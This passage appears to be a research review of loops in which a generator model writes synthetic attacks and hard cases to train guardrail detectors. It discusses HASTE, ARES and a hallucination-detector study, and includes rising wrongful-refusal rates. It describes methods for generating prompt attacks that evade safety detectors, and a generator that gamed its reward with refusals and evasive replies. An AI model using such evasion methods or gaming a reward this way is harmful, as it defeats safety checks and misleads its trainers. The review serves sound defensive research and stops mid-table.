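# Steering synthetic training data toward a detector's blind spots, and the risks of closed generator-detector loops

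## The detector, the generator and the controller that steers it

A detector is a model that labels whether a piece of text belongs to an unwanted class, such as prompts that ask for help with a crime, claims that a source document does not support, or fake news. Developers place detectors of harmful prompts, called guardrails, in front of a chat model to screen what users send it.

A detector learns from labelled examples. When there are too few, a second model, the generator, can write more. A third part, the controller, records where the detector fails and sets what the generator writes next. The controller can be a simple formula or a language model working as an agent, which some papers call a meta-agent. The three parts work in repeated rounds, forming a loop. The loop is closed when the new data, labels and scores come mostly or entirely from models in the loop.

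Detectors make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless text that the detector flags, and a false negative is an unwanted text that it lets through. AWS's glossary *Machine learning measurements* calls the first a "false alarm" and the second a "miss". The miss rate is the share of unwanted texts that the detector lets through, and a blind spot is a kind of unwanted text that it misses much more often than others. A detector that flags everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless, so a falling miss rate means little unless the false-alarm rate is reported too.

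Much of the closest research has no separate detector. Instead, researchers train a chat model to refuse harmful requests and count an unsafe answer as a miss. The loop has the same structure, but writing answers is a different task from assigning labels, so results for chat models are only indirect evidence about detectors.

### Why developers build such loops

Real examples of unwanted text are scarce, and labelling them is expensive. *Fence* (2026), a paper on small guardrail models, lists the lack of adversarial examples among the major obstacles to training them and says that human annotation at the necessary scale is often infeasible. Training is even harder for a company that wants a detector for its own policy, since it may have the policy text but hardly any labelled violations. *BARRED* (2026) addresses this situation.

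Privacy is a further reason to avoid real user messages. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Apple worked around the shortage. Experts drew up risk categories, and people wrote seed examples for each, with particular attention to borderline cases. Language models then expanded the list of concepts, put them into sentences a user might type, and varied the style and tone. Invented queries may lack the complexity and noise of real ones, so a detector can do well on synthetic text and badly on real text.

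A fixed stock of synthetic data also quickly stops being useful, because once the detector learns to catch it, more data of the same kind teaches the detector little. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason detectors of unsupported claims soon plateau.

The effect is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the attempts with a higher score, the reward, more likely in future. One common method compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task. If all of them succeed or all of them fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. *SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about mathematics problems and keeps only synthetic problems of middling difficulty, for example those that the model solves in 25 to 75 percent of tries.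 In ordinary training on labelled examples, by contrast, a case that the detector gets badly wrong still produces a large correction. Under either method, a case that it already labels correctly and with confidence produces almost no correction.

Generating more data does not fix the detector's blind spots. According to *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a generator without guidance tends to produce too many examples that the trained model already handles well, so each new batch is easier than it should be. The controller is there to prevent this by basing the next batch on observed failures.

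### One round

Each round starts when the generator writes a batch of candidate cases, say several hundred prompts meant to get past a guardrail. Each candidate needs a label. The class the generator was told to produce can serve as one, but language models do not follow instructions reliably, and Ilin and colleagues treat all such initial labels as weak. If the generator writes a harmless prompt when told to write a harmful one, the detector correctly lets it pass, but the label makes this count as a miss.

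A label gate checks, independently of the detector's score, that a case belongs to its intended class. For some tasks, a short program can do this. In *AutoSFT* (2026), a program verifies exactly whether instructions such as avoiding commas were followed, and an independent review checks meaning. No such program exists for "harmful" or "misleading", so a label gate for a detector has to rely on people or other models, both of which make mistakes.

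The current detector then labels the cases that passed the gate, and the controller collects the hard examples, which are those the detector got wrong or nearly wrong. Ilin and colleagues rank cases by the classifier's loss, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. They discard the 20 percent with the highest loss as probable errors or outliers, and from the rest keep those with a loss above the dataset's average. They describe the 20 percent cutoff as a rule of thumb. It can discard the detector's worst blind spots along with labelling mistakes, because both can produce a very high loss and the loss alone is not enough to distinguish them.

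Next the controller groups the misses by category, computes a miss rate for each and chooses the make-up of the next batch. Finally the developers retrain the detector, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the existing model further on a smaller set of new examples. That set should also contain harmless text. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs every risky example with a harmless one that shares its surface features, so the detector cannot succeed by reacting to a suspicious word. The developers may also add cases from earlier rounds, a practice called replay.

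Developers should set aside a sample of cases, called an out-of-loop test set, before the first round and never use it to steer generation or training. Without it, they can score the detector only on cases that the loop produced, and that score can rise or fall because the cases changed.

### Steering by choice and steering by reward

A controller can steer by choice, changing the generator's instructions, seed examples or category quotas but not its parameters. For example, Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, set how many of the generator's seeds are examples the detector missed earlier. In several recent systems, a language model makes these choices. In *Autodata* (2026), an agent reads a judge's feedback and rewrites the generator's prompt to find tasks that a strong model can solve and a weak one cannot. In *AutoSFT*, one agent reads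 the evaluation results each round and generates examples only for skills in short supply, while a meta-agent decides whether to include them in training. Both systems train general language models, so they illustrate the control mechanism but are not evidence about detectors.

Steering by reward changes the generator itself, using the detector's errors as a reinforcement learning reward. Yang and colleagues, for example, reward a generator for false claims that their detector has trouble catching. Ilin and colleagues use the classifier's loss as the reward. They subtract the batch average and divide by the batch's standard deviation, so a prompt earns a positive score only if it is harder for the classifier than the batch average. A penalty keeps the new generator close to the previous version. The generator shifts towards whatever prompts raise the loss, without anyone specifying which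 kinds are wanted.

Three older terms describe parts of this arrangement. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs constructed to make it fail. In self-play, a model improves by competing with a copy of itself or with another model that learns alongside it. A curriculum orders training examples by difficulty, traditionally from easy to hard. In a generator-detector loop, this order isn't fixed in advance, because difficulty depends on what the detector currently misses.

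People can inspect steering by choice, because a quota is a number in a table and a prompt is a paragraph that an engineer can read and correct. But the controller can only request kinds of case that a person or model has already described. Steering by reward can in principle find weaknesses that are on no list, although a reward based only on the detector's error doesn't measure whether the label is right. A harmless prompt labelled "harmful" therefore scores as well as a harmful prompt that evades the detector. Label gates matter under both forms of steering, but more under reward, which constantly pushes the generator toward such shortcuts.

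The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because Ilin and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the generator on hard examples without a reward. This changed the generator's parameters, but a human-readable selection rule steered it.

### A budget of 1,000 cases

A small invented example shows how the arithmetic behaves. Suppose a controller has a budget of 1,000 new cases per round and three categories of unwanted prompt, A, B and C, with miss rates of 5, 10 and 40 percent. It divides the budget in proportion to the miss rates:

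cases for a category = budget × (its miss rate ÷ the sum of all the miss rates)

The sum is 55, so category A receives 1,000 × 5/55, or 91 cases. Liang and colleagues use the same rule to divide a budget of synthetic mathematics problems among topics. After retraining, the miss rates are 12, 10 and 8 percent, and the controller applies the rule again. A fourth category, D, also occurs in real use, but nobody listed it.

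| Category | Miss rate before round 1 | Cases in round 1 | Miss rate after retraining | Cases in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 91 | 12% | 400 |
| B | 10% | 182 | 10% | 333 |
| C | 40% | 727 | 8% | 267 |
| D (not listed) | unknown | 0 | unknown | 0 |

By the controller's own figures, category C, the blind spot, fell from 40 to 8 percent, and the plain average of the three rates fell from 18.3 to 10 percent. Category A rose from 5 to 12 percent because of forgetting, which means the detector fails again on cases it handled before. The controller's second split therefore sends 400 cases to A, leaving fewer for C, which may then get worse. *AutoGym* (2026), a system that generates practice tasks for AI agents, limits the size of each adjustment to reduce this kind of oscillation.

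*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which trains a chat model to refuse, formally defines forgetting by taking the attacks that succeeded in an earlier round and measuring how much more often, on average, they succeed now. This definition does not quite fit the example, because it leaves out any case that the model handled in round one and fails in round two. Testing one fixed set of cases before and after each round would catch those failures.

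Narrowing means that the generator's output concentrates on fewer kinds of case over successive rounds. An even split would have given C 333 cases, but the rule gave it 727. If C had then stayed at 40 percent while A and B improved to 2 and 4 percent, the next split would be 43 cases for A, 87 for B and 870 for C. A category can stay at 40 percent because it is difficult or because many of its cases are mislabeled, and the rule assigns it more cases either way. Narrowing can also happen inside a category, where the quotas don't show it, if the 727 cases all use the same trick in different words.

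Yu and colleagues measure spread with normalised entropy, which is 1 when every category has an equal share and 0 when one category has everything. They define collapse as entropy below a chosen threshold. For the splits in the table, entropy rises from 0.69 in round one to 0.99 in round two, which looks like an almost perfect recovery. When D is included, the figures are 0.55 and 0.78. Measured coverage, or how well the generated data represents the range of real cases, therefore depends on which categories are counted. The detector could miss 60 percent of D without changing any number in the controller's records.

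The generated data can also drift away from the cases that occur in use. If, leaving D aside, 80 percent of real unwanted prompts belong to A and 10 percent each to B and C, a batch in those proportions would hold 800 cases from A, but the controller allocated 91. Under this assumption, the overall miss rate weighted by real use rises from 9 percent before the round to 11.4 percent after it, even though the controller's average nearly halves.

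These calculations treat the miss rates as known, but they are estimates. If the 5 percent for category A came from one miss in 20 tests, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 25 percent. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, explains the exact binomial method for calculating such intervals and recommends it for small samples or few failures. With B and C unchanged, A's share could be anywhere from two or three cases to about 330 across that interval. A category with a true miss rate of 5 percent also has a 36 percent chance of showing no misses in 20 tests, and the proportional rule would then give it no cases.

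The apparent forgetting in A is also uncertain. The detector missed 5 of 100 tests the first time and 12 of 100 the second. The intervals for those miss rates, roughly 1.6 to 11.3 percent and 6.4 to 20 percent, overlap enough that chance could account for the rise. Finer categories make the problem worse because the same number of tests is divided among more of them. *FailureScope* (2026), a method for diagnosing the weaknesses of language models, requires at least three tests per cluster before it treats a failure rate as reliable. Three tests are weak evidence for setting a budget, since no misses in three is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 70 percent.

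## Experiments with a controller that chooses what to generate next

Some controllers track what the synthetic dataset already contains and direct the generator to produce what is missing. Others track the trained model's errors and request more examples like the ones it got wrong. These approaches can lead to different data, because a detector may do well on a topic missing from the dataset and still have a blind spot within a topic that has thousands of examples.

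Only two of the experiments below, GRAID and HASTE, train a separate detector. The rest train chat models or agents that use software tools.

### Following gaps in the data

*Data Advisor* (2024), from the University of Southern California and Amazon, uses a language model as an adviser that monitors the growing dataset. The adviser keeps a summary of the safety issues that the generated prompts cover. After each addition, it updates the summary using only the old summary and the new prompt, so it never has to reread the whole dataset. It then identifies one weakness, for example that cyberbullying hardly appears, and the generator receives that weakness with a few example prompts.

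The researchers generated 10,000 prompts in this way and another 10,000 with Self-Instruct, an older method in which the generator sees only examples from a growing pool. A safety-trained chat model wrote safe answers for both sets. The researchers then fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models on each set, mixed with 9,000 ordinary instructions. On CatQA, a test of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories, the share of safe answers rose by an average of 51.6 percentage points with the adviser and 41.5 points with Self-Instruct. On BeaverTails, which has 700 questions in 14 categories, the gains were 31.3 and 26.7 points. The prompts generated with the adviser were also much less repetitive.

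The adviser never received the trained models' answers. The researchers deliberately treated the model to be trained as unknown, so one dataset could serve several models, but the adviser could not distinguish a rare topic from a difficult one. They measured usefulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in general knowledge and school subjects, which would not reveal whether a model had begun to refuse harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

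In *GRAID*, Rad, Purpura and colleagues at the US bank Capital One (2025) apply a geometric version of the same idea to classifiers of harmful text. Their record is a set of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. In the first stage, they train a language model to reconstruct a text from its embedding and class label. The embedding holds too little information for an exact copy, so the model produces a new text similar to the original.

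In the second stage, another model rewrites these texts and an evaluator checks each result. The rewritten text must be far enough from the original in the embedding space, keep the same class label and include at least one of the requested changes. If it fails, the evaluator returns the reasons to the model, which tries again.

The team started with 600 examples per class, added 600 generated ones per class and then added 1,200 rewritten ones. It trained two classifiers on each version and tested them on two public datasets. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, rose by 0.09 to 0.12 from the original data to the full version. Some of that gain may come from having more data, and none of the training sets isolates the effect of targeting particular positions.

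A fairer comparison used the same amount of rewritten text but skipped the evaluation step. Classifiers trained on this unchecked text scored 0.01 to 0.05 lower than those trained on checked text. In one of the four cases, the classifier trained on unchecked text scored 0.63, below the 0.67 reached with the smaller first-stage dataset. The checks therefore account for a measurable part of the benefit, but the evidence for the geometric targeting is weaker.

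GRAID does not use the classifier's errors. On one dataset, a classifier's F1 score for illegal activities rose from 0.56 to 0.80, while its score for controversial topics fell from 0.76 to 0.70. A controller that uses only the data cannot detect or correct such a drop.

### Following the model's errors

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues steer generation with the errors of two models at once, a chat model and the reward model that scores its answers during training. Training strengthens behaviour that the reward model scores highly, so a high score for a harmful answer may teach the chat model to produce more like it. A reward model is closer to a detector than a chat model is, although it ranks answers rather than sorting them into classes.

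A third model, the Safety Mentor, builds each test prompt from four components: a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. It also writes one harmful and one safe answer to the prompt. A filter discards prompts that are not harmful. The chat model then answers the prompt, a judge model rates that answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and the reward model scores the two prepared answers. Together, these scores show whether the chat model, the reward model or both failed.

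After a period of uniform sampling, the controller raises the weight of every component that contributed to a failure:

new weight = the smaller of 0.15 and old weight × (1 + 0.2 × judge score ÷ 5 + 0.2 × reward score ÷ 40)

The reward term counts for at most 0.2, so one failure can raise a weight by no more than 40 percent. Suppose a category has ten topics, each with a weight of 0.10. One failure with the highest scores raises a topic's weight to 0.14, which becomes 0.135 after the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. A second would raise it to almost 0.19, but the cap limits it to 0.15. The controller also raises the weight of the whole category, on the assumption that related topics will work too. The researchers tried coefficients from 0.1 to 0.3 and found that the controller learned slowly at the lowest value and risked collapsing onto a few components at the highest.

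In a category with six topics or fewer, the rule as printed would lower the weight of a topic that had just exposed a failure, because an equal share is already above the 0.15 cap.

To test the steering itself, the team repaired the same models with data from adaptive sampling and with data from uniform sampling. On StrongReject and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, 97 and 95 percent of answers were safe with adaptive sampling, compared with 91 and 88 percent with uniform sampling. MMLU scores were identical. This is good evidence that directing sampling toward errors helped, since both conditions used the same components and repair procedure. But the comparison leaves out wrongful refusals, which rose from 10 to 19 percent elsewhere in the study when the researchers removed a dataset of harmless borderline requests from the training mix.

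In the first round, 63.5 percent of the Safety Mentor's attempts exposed a failure, and after the repair only 4.3 percent did. This drop should be given less weight because it was to be expected when the second round used the same search procedure that had supplied the training data. Liang, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that coverage depends on their list of components, that the system handles only single-turn text, and that a judge with blind spots would miss some harms. Three human annotators agreed with the judge on at least 96 percent of 100 sampled answers, which supports its labels but cannot show what the component list left out.

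*AutoGym* uses a different rule, which moves away from the hardest tasks. The agent attempts each task several times, and the controller calculates a success rate for each capability, such as combining information from several sources. The controller makes tasks easier on that dimension if the rate is below 0.30 and harder if it is above 0.80, with a limit on the size of each change.

This rule gives nearly the opposite result to the proportional rule when applied to the three categories in the earlier budget example. It would make categories A and B harder, because their success rates are 95 and 90 percent. It would leave category C unchanged, because its 60 percent success rate falls in the middle band. The lower threshold suits reinforcement learning, where a model learns nothing from constant failure, but a detector trained on labelled examples needs more of the text that it nearly always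 misses.

In one trial, *AutoGym* analysed the failures of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and generated 92 tasks about dates, schedules and time zones. About 41 percent of them were of medium or high difficulty for that model, compared with 11 percent for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The controller had evidently targeted a real weakness. The trial did not test whether training on such tasks removes the weakness.

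The weighting rule in ARES only redistributes effort over a fixed list, so a category missing from the list, like D in the earlier example, never receives any cases. *AutoGym* adds to its list when its failure analysis finds a recurring task structure that is missing. Yang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Don't Know*, describe EvoSyn, which makes such additions a central part of the loop. EvoSyn describes tasks by factors, such as the user's goal or the tools required, each with a fixed set of values. After each round of training, one agent reviews the failures and either shifts the budget among existing factors or adds a new one. A new factor must rest on evidence from the failures, have a limited set of understandable values, differ from existing factors and be something the generator can control.

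On CAR-Bench, one of two benchmarks in the study, the agent trained in the first round was weak at tasks that required many changes to the environment. EvoSyn added the number of changes as a factor and generated more tasks with many of them. The agent was next weak at tasks that required a lot of reading before a decision, and EvoSyn added a factor for that too. The success rate rose from 60.7 percent after the first round to 65.5 percent and then 72.6 percent. A version that started from the same first round but kept adding data without changing its approach reached 62.7 percent, then fell to 61.3 percent.

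Shifting the budget seems to have mattered more than extending the list. Removing the agent that allocates the budget lowered final success on CAR-Bench by 18.6 points, compared with 9.3 points for removing the agent that revises the list. On an airline customer-service task, the losses were 10 and 4 points, respectively.

Yang, Ping and colleagues also report that a control without access to failures proposed six new factors and found neither of the two that EvoSyn adopted. That comparison is partly circular, because EvoSyn's own choices define the right answer. The feedback comes from a held-out diagnostic set in the same environment, so the final scores are a clean test only if they come from different tasks. The system can discover a missing factor only if the diagnostic tasks include it, so it would not discover a category of unwanted text that appears in neither the generated data nor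 the diagnostic set.

### HASTE: mining a detector's misses

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether hard-example mining, which uses a detector's misses to generate new cases, produces a better detector. They all work for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the result. Their system, HASTE, deals with prompt attacks, which are inputs meant to override a chat model's instructions or get past its safety training.

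The team collected about 4,500 attack prompts and set 1,000 aside before the first round as an out-of-loop test set. The other 3,500 became the original seeds. GPT-4o received five seeds for each new attack it wrote. In the baseline, all five were original seeds. In the balanced setting, three were original seeds and two were attacks the detector had missed in the previous round, a 3:2 mix. In the most aggressive setting, all five were earlier misses, a 0:5 mix.

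In some runs, a second model also paraphrased the finished prompts. In others, the team randomly changed capitals, spacing and punctuation, or placed the text in another format. Each run generated 500 prompts in four categories: role play, manipulated objectives, obfuscation and other techniques. The team added an equal number of harmless prompts from a separate collection and altered them in the same ways, so that the detector could not treat an alteration as a sign of an attack.

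Chen and colleagues report two sets of results in separate tables. The first gives the original detector's accuracy on the data generated inside the loop. The second gives the accuracy of retrained detectors on the out-of-loop test set. Side by side, the main settings look like this:

| Original seeds : missed seeds | Paraphrase | In-loop accuracy of the original detector, round 10 | Out-of-loop accuracy after retraining at round 5 | Out-of-loop accuracy after retraining at round 10 |
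|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:0 | No | 93.49% | 81.06% | 92.80% |
| 5:0 | Yes | 66.16% | 93.94% | 94.14% |
| 3:2 | No | 83.54% | 92.82% | 93.74% |
| 3:2 | Yes | 57.18% | 93.94% | 93.84% |
| 0:5 | No | 55.21% | 93.62% | 93.96% |
| 0:5 | Yes | 31.76% | 93.23% | 94.24% |

Before any of this, the original detector scored 95.91 percent in the loop and 82.12 percent on the out-of-loop set.

Mining produced text that the original detector misclassified. With the 0:5 mix and paraphrase, in-loop accuracy fell from 95.91 to 31.76 percent. Most of the drop came in the first round, which lowered accuracy to 37 percent. The next nine rounds lowered it by only another five points.

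But training on the harder data barely changed the detector's score. The detector retrained with mining and paraphrase scored 94.24 percent on the out-of-loop set, against 94.14 percent with paraphrase alone. On 1,000 prompts, that is a difference of one prompt. Sampling error alone is about ±1.5 points for each figure, so the experiment provides no evidence that adding mining to paraphrasing helped.

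The claim that mining saves time has the same weakness. After five rounds, the detector trained with the 0:5 mix scored 93.62 percent, while plain generation had reached 81.06 percent and needed ten rounds to catch up. The team describes this as halving the number of rounds. But paraphrase alone had reached 93.94 percent by round five, without using any record of the detector's errors.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that their mined attacks lead to more durable robustness. They cite a detector whose accuracy, they say, fell to about 31 percent under these attacks and recovered to 93.96 percent after exposure to them, but the two figures come from different runs. Accuracy fell to 31.76 percent in the run that combined mining with paraphrase. The recovery to 93.96 percent came from the run without paraphrase, where in-loop accuracy had fallen only to 55.21 percent.

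The argument would fail even with the right numbers paired, because the low figure is for the original detector and is no evidence of how a retrained detector would handle the same attacks. A test of durability would try each retrained detector on the attacks mined in the other runs, or on attacks that people collected later. The researchers acknowledge the near-equal final scores and suggest that their test set may be too easy to reveal the difference. That is possible, but they would need to run a harder test to find out.

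HASTE also probably never closed the loop fully, because no reported result shows a retrained detector choosing the seeds for a later round. The methods section describes fine-tuning the detector, with mined samples joining the training pool after each round. According to the results section, however, the original, static detector produced the in-loop scores, and the table of those scores covers all ten rounds without retraining. The retrained versions from rounds five and ten appear only in the out-of-loop test. HASTE therefore tests repeated mining against a fixed detector and cannot show whether a detector that changes between rounds would forget old attacks or keep the controller switching back and forth.

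The in-loop scores are also difficult to interpret because the paper describes what they measure in two ways. In one place, it says the in-loop test data is half attacks and half harmless prompts. A detector that missed every attack but passed every harmless prompt would score 50 percent on that data, so a score of 31.76 percent would mean that the detector also flagged at least 36 percent of the harmless prompts. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same measure as performance on the synthetic malicious prompts, which would mean that the detector missed about 68 percent of them. A controller would need different data to repair each of these failures.

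The original detector's larger problem appears to have been false alarms. On the out-of-loop set, it wrongly flagged 29.6 percent of harmless prompts. After five rounds with the 3:2 mix, the rate was 9.7 percent. The detector had much less room to improve on attacks, since it already caught between 92.8 and 97.6 percent in each category. The miss rate fell most for obfuscated attacks, from 7.2 to 1 percent. Generation with all the text alterations but no mining achieved most of the same improvement, with a false alarm rate of 12.8 percent and a miss rate of 2.1 percent for obfuscated attacks.

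When the team also applied all the alterations to the out-of-loop prompts, retraining with the 3:2 mix cut false alarms from 72.4 to 9.7 percent but raised the miss rate for role-play attacks from 1.6 to 11.8 percent. The category figures warrant some caution, because two pairs of settings have identical entries in every category even though their overall accuracies differ. Still, they show why a single accuracy figure is a poor guide, since an operator who mainly fears missed attacks might prefer the original detector on altered text despite its far lower accuracy.

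### The hardest half against a random half

HASTE changed the generator's seeds, so its runs differed in many ways. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) isolated the effect of choosing hard examples by selecting them from a fixed pool of prompts. The experiment trained chat models to refuse and had a single round.

The researchers took 5,000 harmful prompts with adversarial wording and collected 64 answers to each from the model they intended to train. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was harmful, and a prompt's hardness score was the share of its answers judged harmful. The researchers kept prompts that sometimes but not always produced a harmful answer, because they needed at least one safe answer to train on. This left 2,388 prompts for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 2,488 for one with 3 billion. They then trained one copy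 of each model on the hardest half of its prompts and another on a random half. Prompts that appeared in both halves had the same safe answer in each.

Training on attacks alone made both models refuse almost anything that resembled an attack, so the useful comparison is the one in which the researchers alternated harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones. The attack success rate in the table is the share of harmful test prompts that still produced a harmful answer. The ranges for wrongful refusal cover two test sets of harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

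| Model and training data | Attack success rate | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.5% | 20.2–22.4% |
| 8B, hardest half | 5.1% | 49.0–51.2% |
| 8B, random half | 7.9% | 30.0–39.8% |
| 3B, before training | 20.1% | 14.3–21.8% |
| 3B, hardest half | 3.4% | 66.2–72.5% |
| 3B, random half | 6.8% | 52.4–54.5% |

The hardest half of the prompts lowered attack success by about 3 points more than the random half did, but raised wrongful refusals by 11 to 19 points more. Gupta and colleagues conclude that selecting hard prompts shifts the balance towards safety but is not strictly better. They suggest that easier attacks may teach a model to make finer distinctions, though they did not test this. The settings list only one random seed, so the size of the gaps could change in a repeat run. The result is more credible because its direction was the same in both models.

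For a detector, the equivalent result would be fewer misses and more false alarms. A developer can get the same result without new data by lowering the score at which the detector flags a text. To show that hard examples make the detector better at separating texts it should flag from texts it shouldn't, an experiment must compare miss rates at the same false-alarm rate. Neither HASTE's comparison of overall accuracies nor ARES's comparison of adaptive and uniform sampling does this.

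When selecting prompts, Gupta and colleagues had to drop the few that produced a harmful answer every time, since those had no safe answer to learn from. But a detector needs only a correct label, so it could train on the cases it always misses.

### When the misses are label errors

A controller that follows errors is unusually sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 prompts that are all meant to be harmful, but 300 of them are really harmless. The detector correctly lets those 300 pass. Of the 700 harmful prompts it misses 10 percent, or 70. The controller sees 1,000 prompts with the label "harmful", of which 370 got through:

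measured miss rate = share of harmless prompts + share of harmful prompts × true miss rate = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37

The detector's true miss rate is 10 percent, but the controller records 37 percent. Of the 370 recorded misses, 300 (about 81 percent) are cases the detector got right.

Suppose there are three categories, each with a true miss rate of 10 percent, and only one has these label errors. The controller records miss rates of 37, 10 and 10 percent. If it divides a budget of 1,000 cases in proportion to these rates, the category with label errors receives 649 cases and the other two about 175 each. Most of the budget goes to that category because of the generator's errors, even though the detector is no weaker there than in the other two.

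Reusing misses as seeds can increase the share of harmless prompts from one round to the next. Consider a simple model in which harmless seeds produce harmless prompts, harmful misses produce harmful ones, and the detector stays the same. With a 0:5 mix, the share of harmless prompts would rise from 30 percent in the first batch to 81 percent in the second and 98 percent in the third. With a 3:2 mix, in which the original seeds keep producing 30 percent harmless text, the share would level off at about 55 percent. Real generators will not follow this model exactly, but it gives a reason to keep some original seeds in every round, even when the mined ones look more productive.

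HASTE may have labeled some harmless prompts as attacks. A judge model rated each generated prompt from 1 to 10 according to GPT-4o's response, and 65 percent of the first batch received a 1. That score can mean either that the prompt was harmless or that it was so plainly malicious that GPT-4o refused at once. The paper gives the minimum score for keeping a prompt as 2 in one place and 1 in another. A minimum of 1 would have kept every harmless prompt and labeled it "attack". A minimum of 2 would have removed these prompts, but also the obvious attacks, which a detector needs to catch too. Neither minimum is an adequate label gate, because the score measures how GPT-4o responded, not whether the prompt is an attack.

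*AutoGym* reports measurements of a similar problem in tasks for agents, where a faulty task or answer key is equivalent to a wrong label. Of 350 generated tasks, 57 percent at first appeared to be hard for Claude Opus 4.6. After three rounds of repair and the removal of tasks that still had defects, 280 tasks remained, of which 39 percent were hard. The number of hard tasks fell from about 200 to about 109, so close to half of the apparent difficulty had come from defects in the tasks.

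Experiments with chat models largely avoid this problem. In ARES and in the study by Gupta and colleagues, the judge rates the model's answer, and a harmless prompt will normally receive a harmless answer, which does not count as a failure. A detector only classifies its input, and that classification can be checked only against the input's label. The success of error-following controllers with chat models therefore probably understates how much a detector's controller depends on its labels.

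Retraining then hides the mistake. A detector trained on harmless prompts labeled "harmful" will begin to flag similar text, and the measured miss rate in that category will fall. The controller's record will show the blind spot as fixed, while users get more false alarms. Testing the detector on harmless prompts labeled outside the loop would expose the error.

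## Experiments with a generator rewarded for fooling the detector

The controllers described so far choose what to generate. Other teams instead train the generator with a reward for producing cases that the detector gets wrong. A case can earn this reward because it is difficult or because its label is wrong, so how well these loops work depends heavily on how labels are determined.

Hallucination Self-Play, in which Yang and colleagues train a detector of unsupported claims, has the most informative controls. Three other studies are useful for comparison. Ilin and colleagues trained a safety classifier with a generator whose reward was the classifier's loss. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic that looks for mistakes in mathematical reasoning. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who built HASTE.) In *RADAR*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a fake news detector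 against a generator that receives written criticism.

| Study | What the detector judges | Rounds | What settles the label of a generated case | Fixed-generator control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (Hallucination Self-Play) | Whether a document supports a claim | 3 on one benchmark, 2 on another | The generator's instruction, plus checks against known answers and names | Yes |
| Ilin and colleagues | Whether a prompt is unsafe | Up to 2 with the reward | The generator's instruction | No |
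| Chen and colleagues (SPC) | Whether a step in a solution is correct | 2 | Whether another model can still solve the problem | No |
| Ma and colleagues (RADAR) | Whether a news article is real | 5 | The generator's instruction | Yes, two |

### The reward in Hallucination Self-Play

The detector receives a document and a claim that a language model made about it. The claim counts as a hallucination if it contradicts the document or the document doesn't support it. The detector lists the unsupported passages, and an empty list means it accepts the claim.

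The detector and the generator start as copies of one base model. The researchers first fine-tune the detector on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers, summaries and descriptions in which people marked the hallucinations. One version of the detector gives only its verdict, and another writes out its reasoning first. RAGTruth contains no written reasoning, so to train the second version, the researchers have the base model make several attempts at each example and keep those that find every marked hallucination. The generator gets no fine-tuning at this stage, only a prompt that asks for a plausible but wrong answer to a question about supplied passages. The questions and passages come from HotpotQA, a public question-answering dataset.

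The two models then train in turn. While the generator trains, the detector stays frozen and judges each generated claim ten times, with enough randomness for its verdicts to differ. The detector's success rate is the share of those verdicts that identify the hallucination.

reward = 0 if the success rate is 0, and otherwise 1 − success rate

The generator receives a reward of 0.1 for a claim that the detector catches in nine of ten attempts (a success rate of 0.9), and 0.8 for a claim it catches in only two (0.2). If the detector never catches the claim, the generator receives nothing, even though the claim fooled the detector every time. The highest possible reward is therefore 0.9, for a claim the detector catches exactly once.

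Yang and colleagues want claims that are hard but solvable, because their detector also trains by reinforcement learning and learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Another reason to distrust a claim that the detector never flags is that it may be true.

The zero rule only partly deals with true claims, because the detector's verdicts vary from one try to the next. If the detector wrongly flags a truthful answer 10 percent of the time, it has a 65 percent chance of flagging that answer at least once in ten tries, and the generator's average reward is 0.55. A hallucination that the detector catches half the time earns slightly less, 0.50 on average. The average reward peaks at about 0.70, for claims that the detector flags 23 percent of the time, whether those claims are true or false.

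### Keeping the false claims false

The generator learned this shortcut when trained on the reward alone, so Yang and colleagues added two label gates. A claim must pass at least one of them to earn any reward.

In the first gate, a program searches the generated response for the correct answer from HotpotQA's answer key, and the base model checks whether that answer appears under another name. If neither finds it, the response passes as contradicting the passages. In the second gate, a name-recognition program looks for names in the response that occur in neither the question nor the passages, and any such name counts as an unsupported fact.

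Refusals and vague replies pass the first gate because, like hallucinations, they don't contain the correct answer. The generator learned to write both, so the team added a penalty of −1 for such trivial answers. Keywords identify refusals, and the base model identifies evasive replies. One example in the base model's instructions asks what year an English chemist who discovered thallium died. A reply that calls William Crookes prominent but gives no year is evasive, while one that wrongly gives 1905 counts as a hallucination and can earn a reward.

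These gates are rough indicators of hallucination. A response that confuses the relationship between two people in the passages is a hallucination, but it fails both gates if it also contains the correct answer and no new names. The generator is not rewarded for that kind of error, so the gates improve the labels but also limit coverage.

The system uses information from outside the loop, since the detector started from human-labelled data and the gates depend on an existing answer key. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe it as improving without external supervision.

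To test the gates and the penalty, the team trained generators without them and examined 500 outputs from each. The team then read ten outputs per generator to see how many were really hallucinations.

| Generator trained with | Average reward | Outputs with a positive reward | Real hallucinations in the sample read by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and penalty | 0.288 | 91 of 500 | 9 of 10 |
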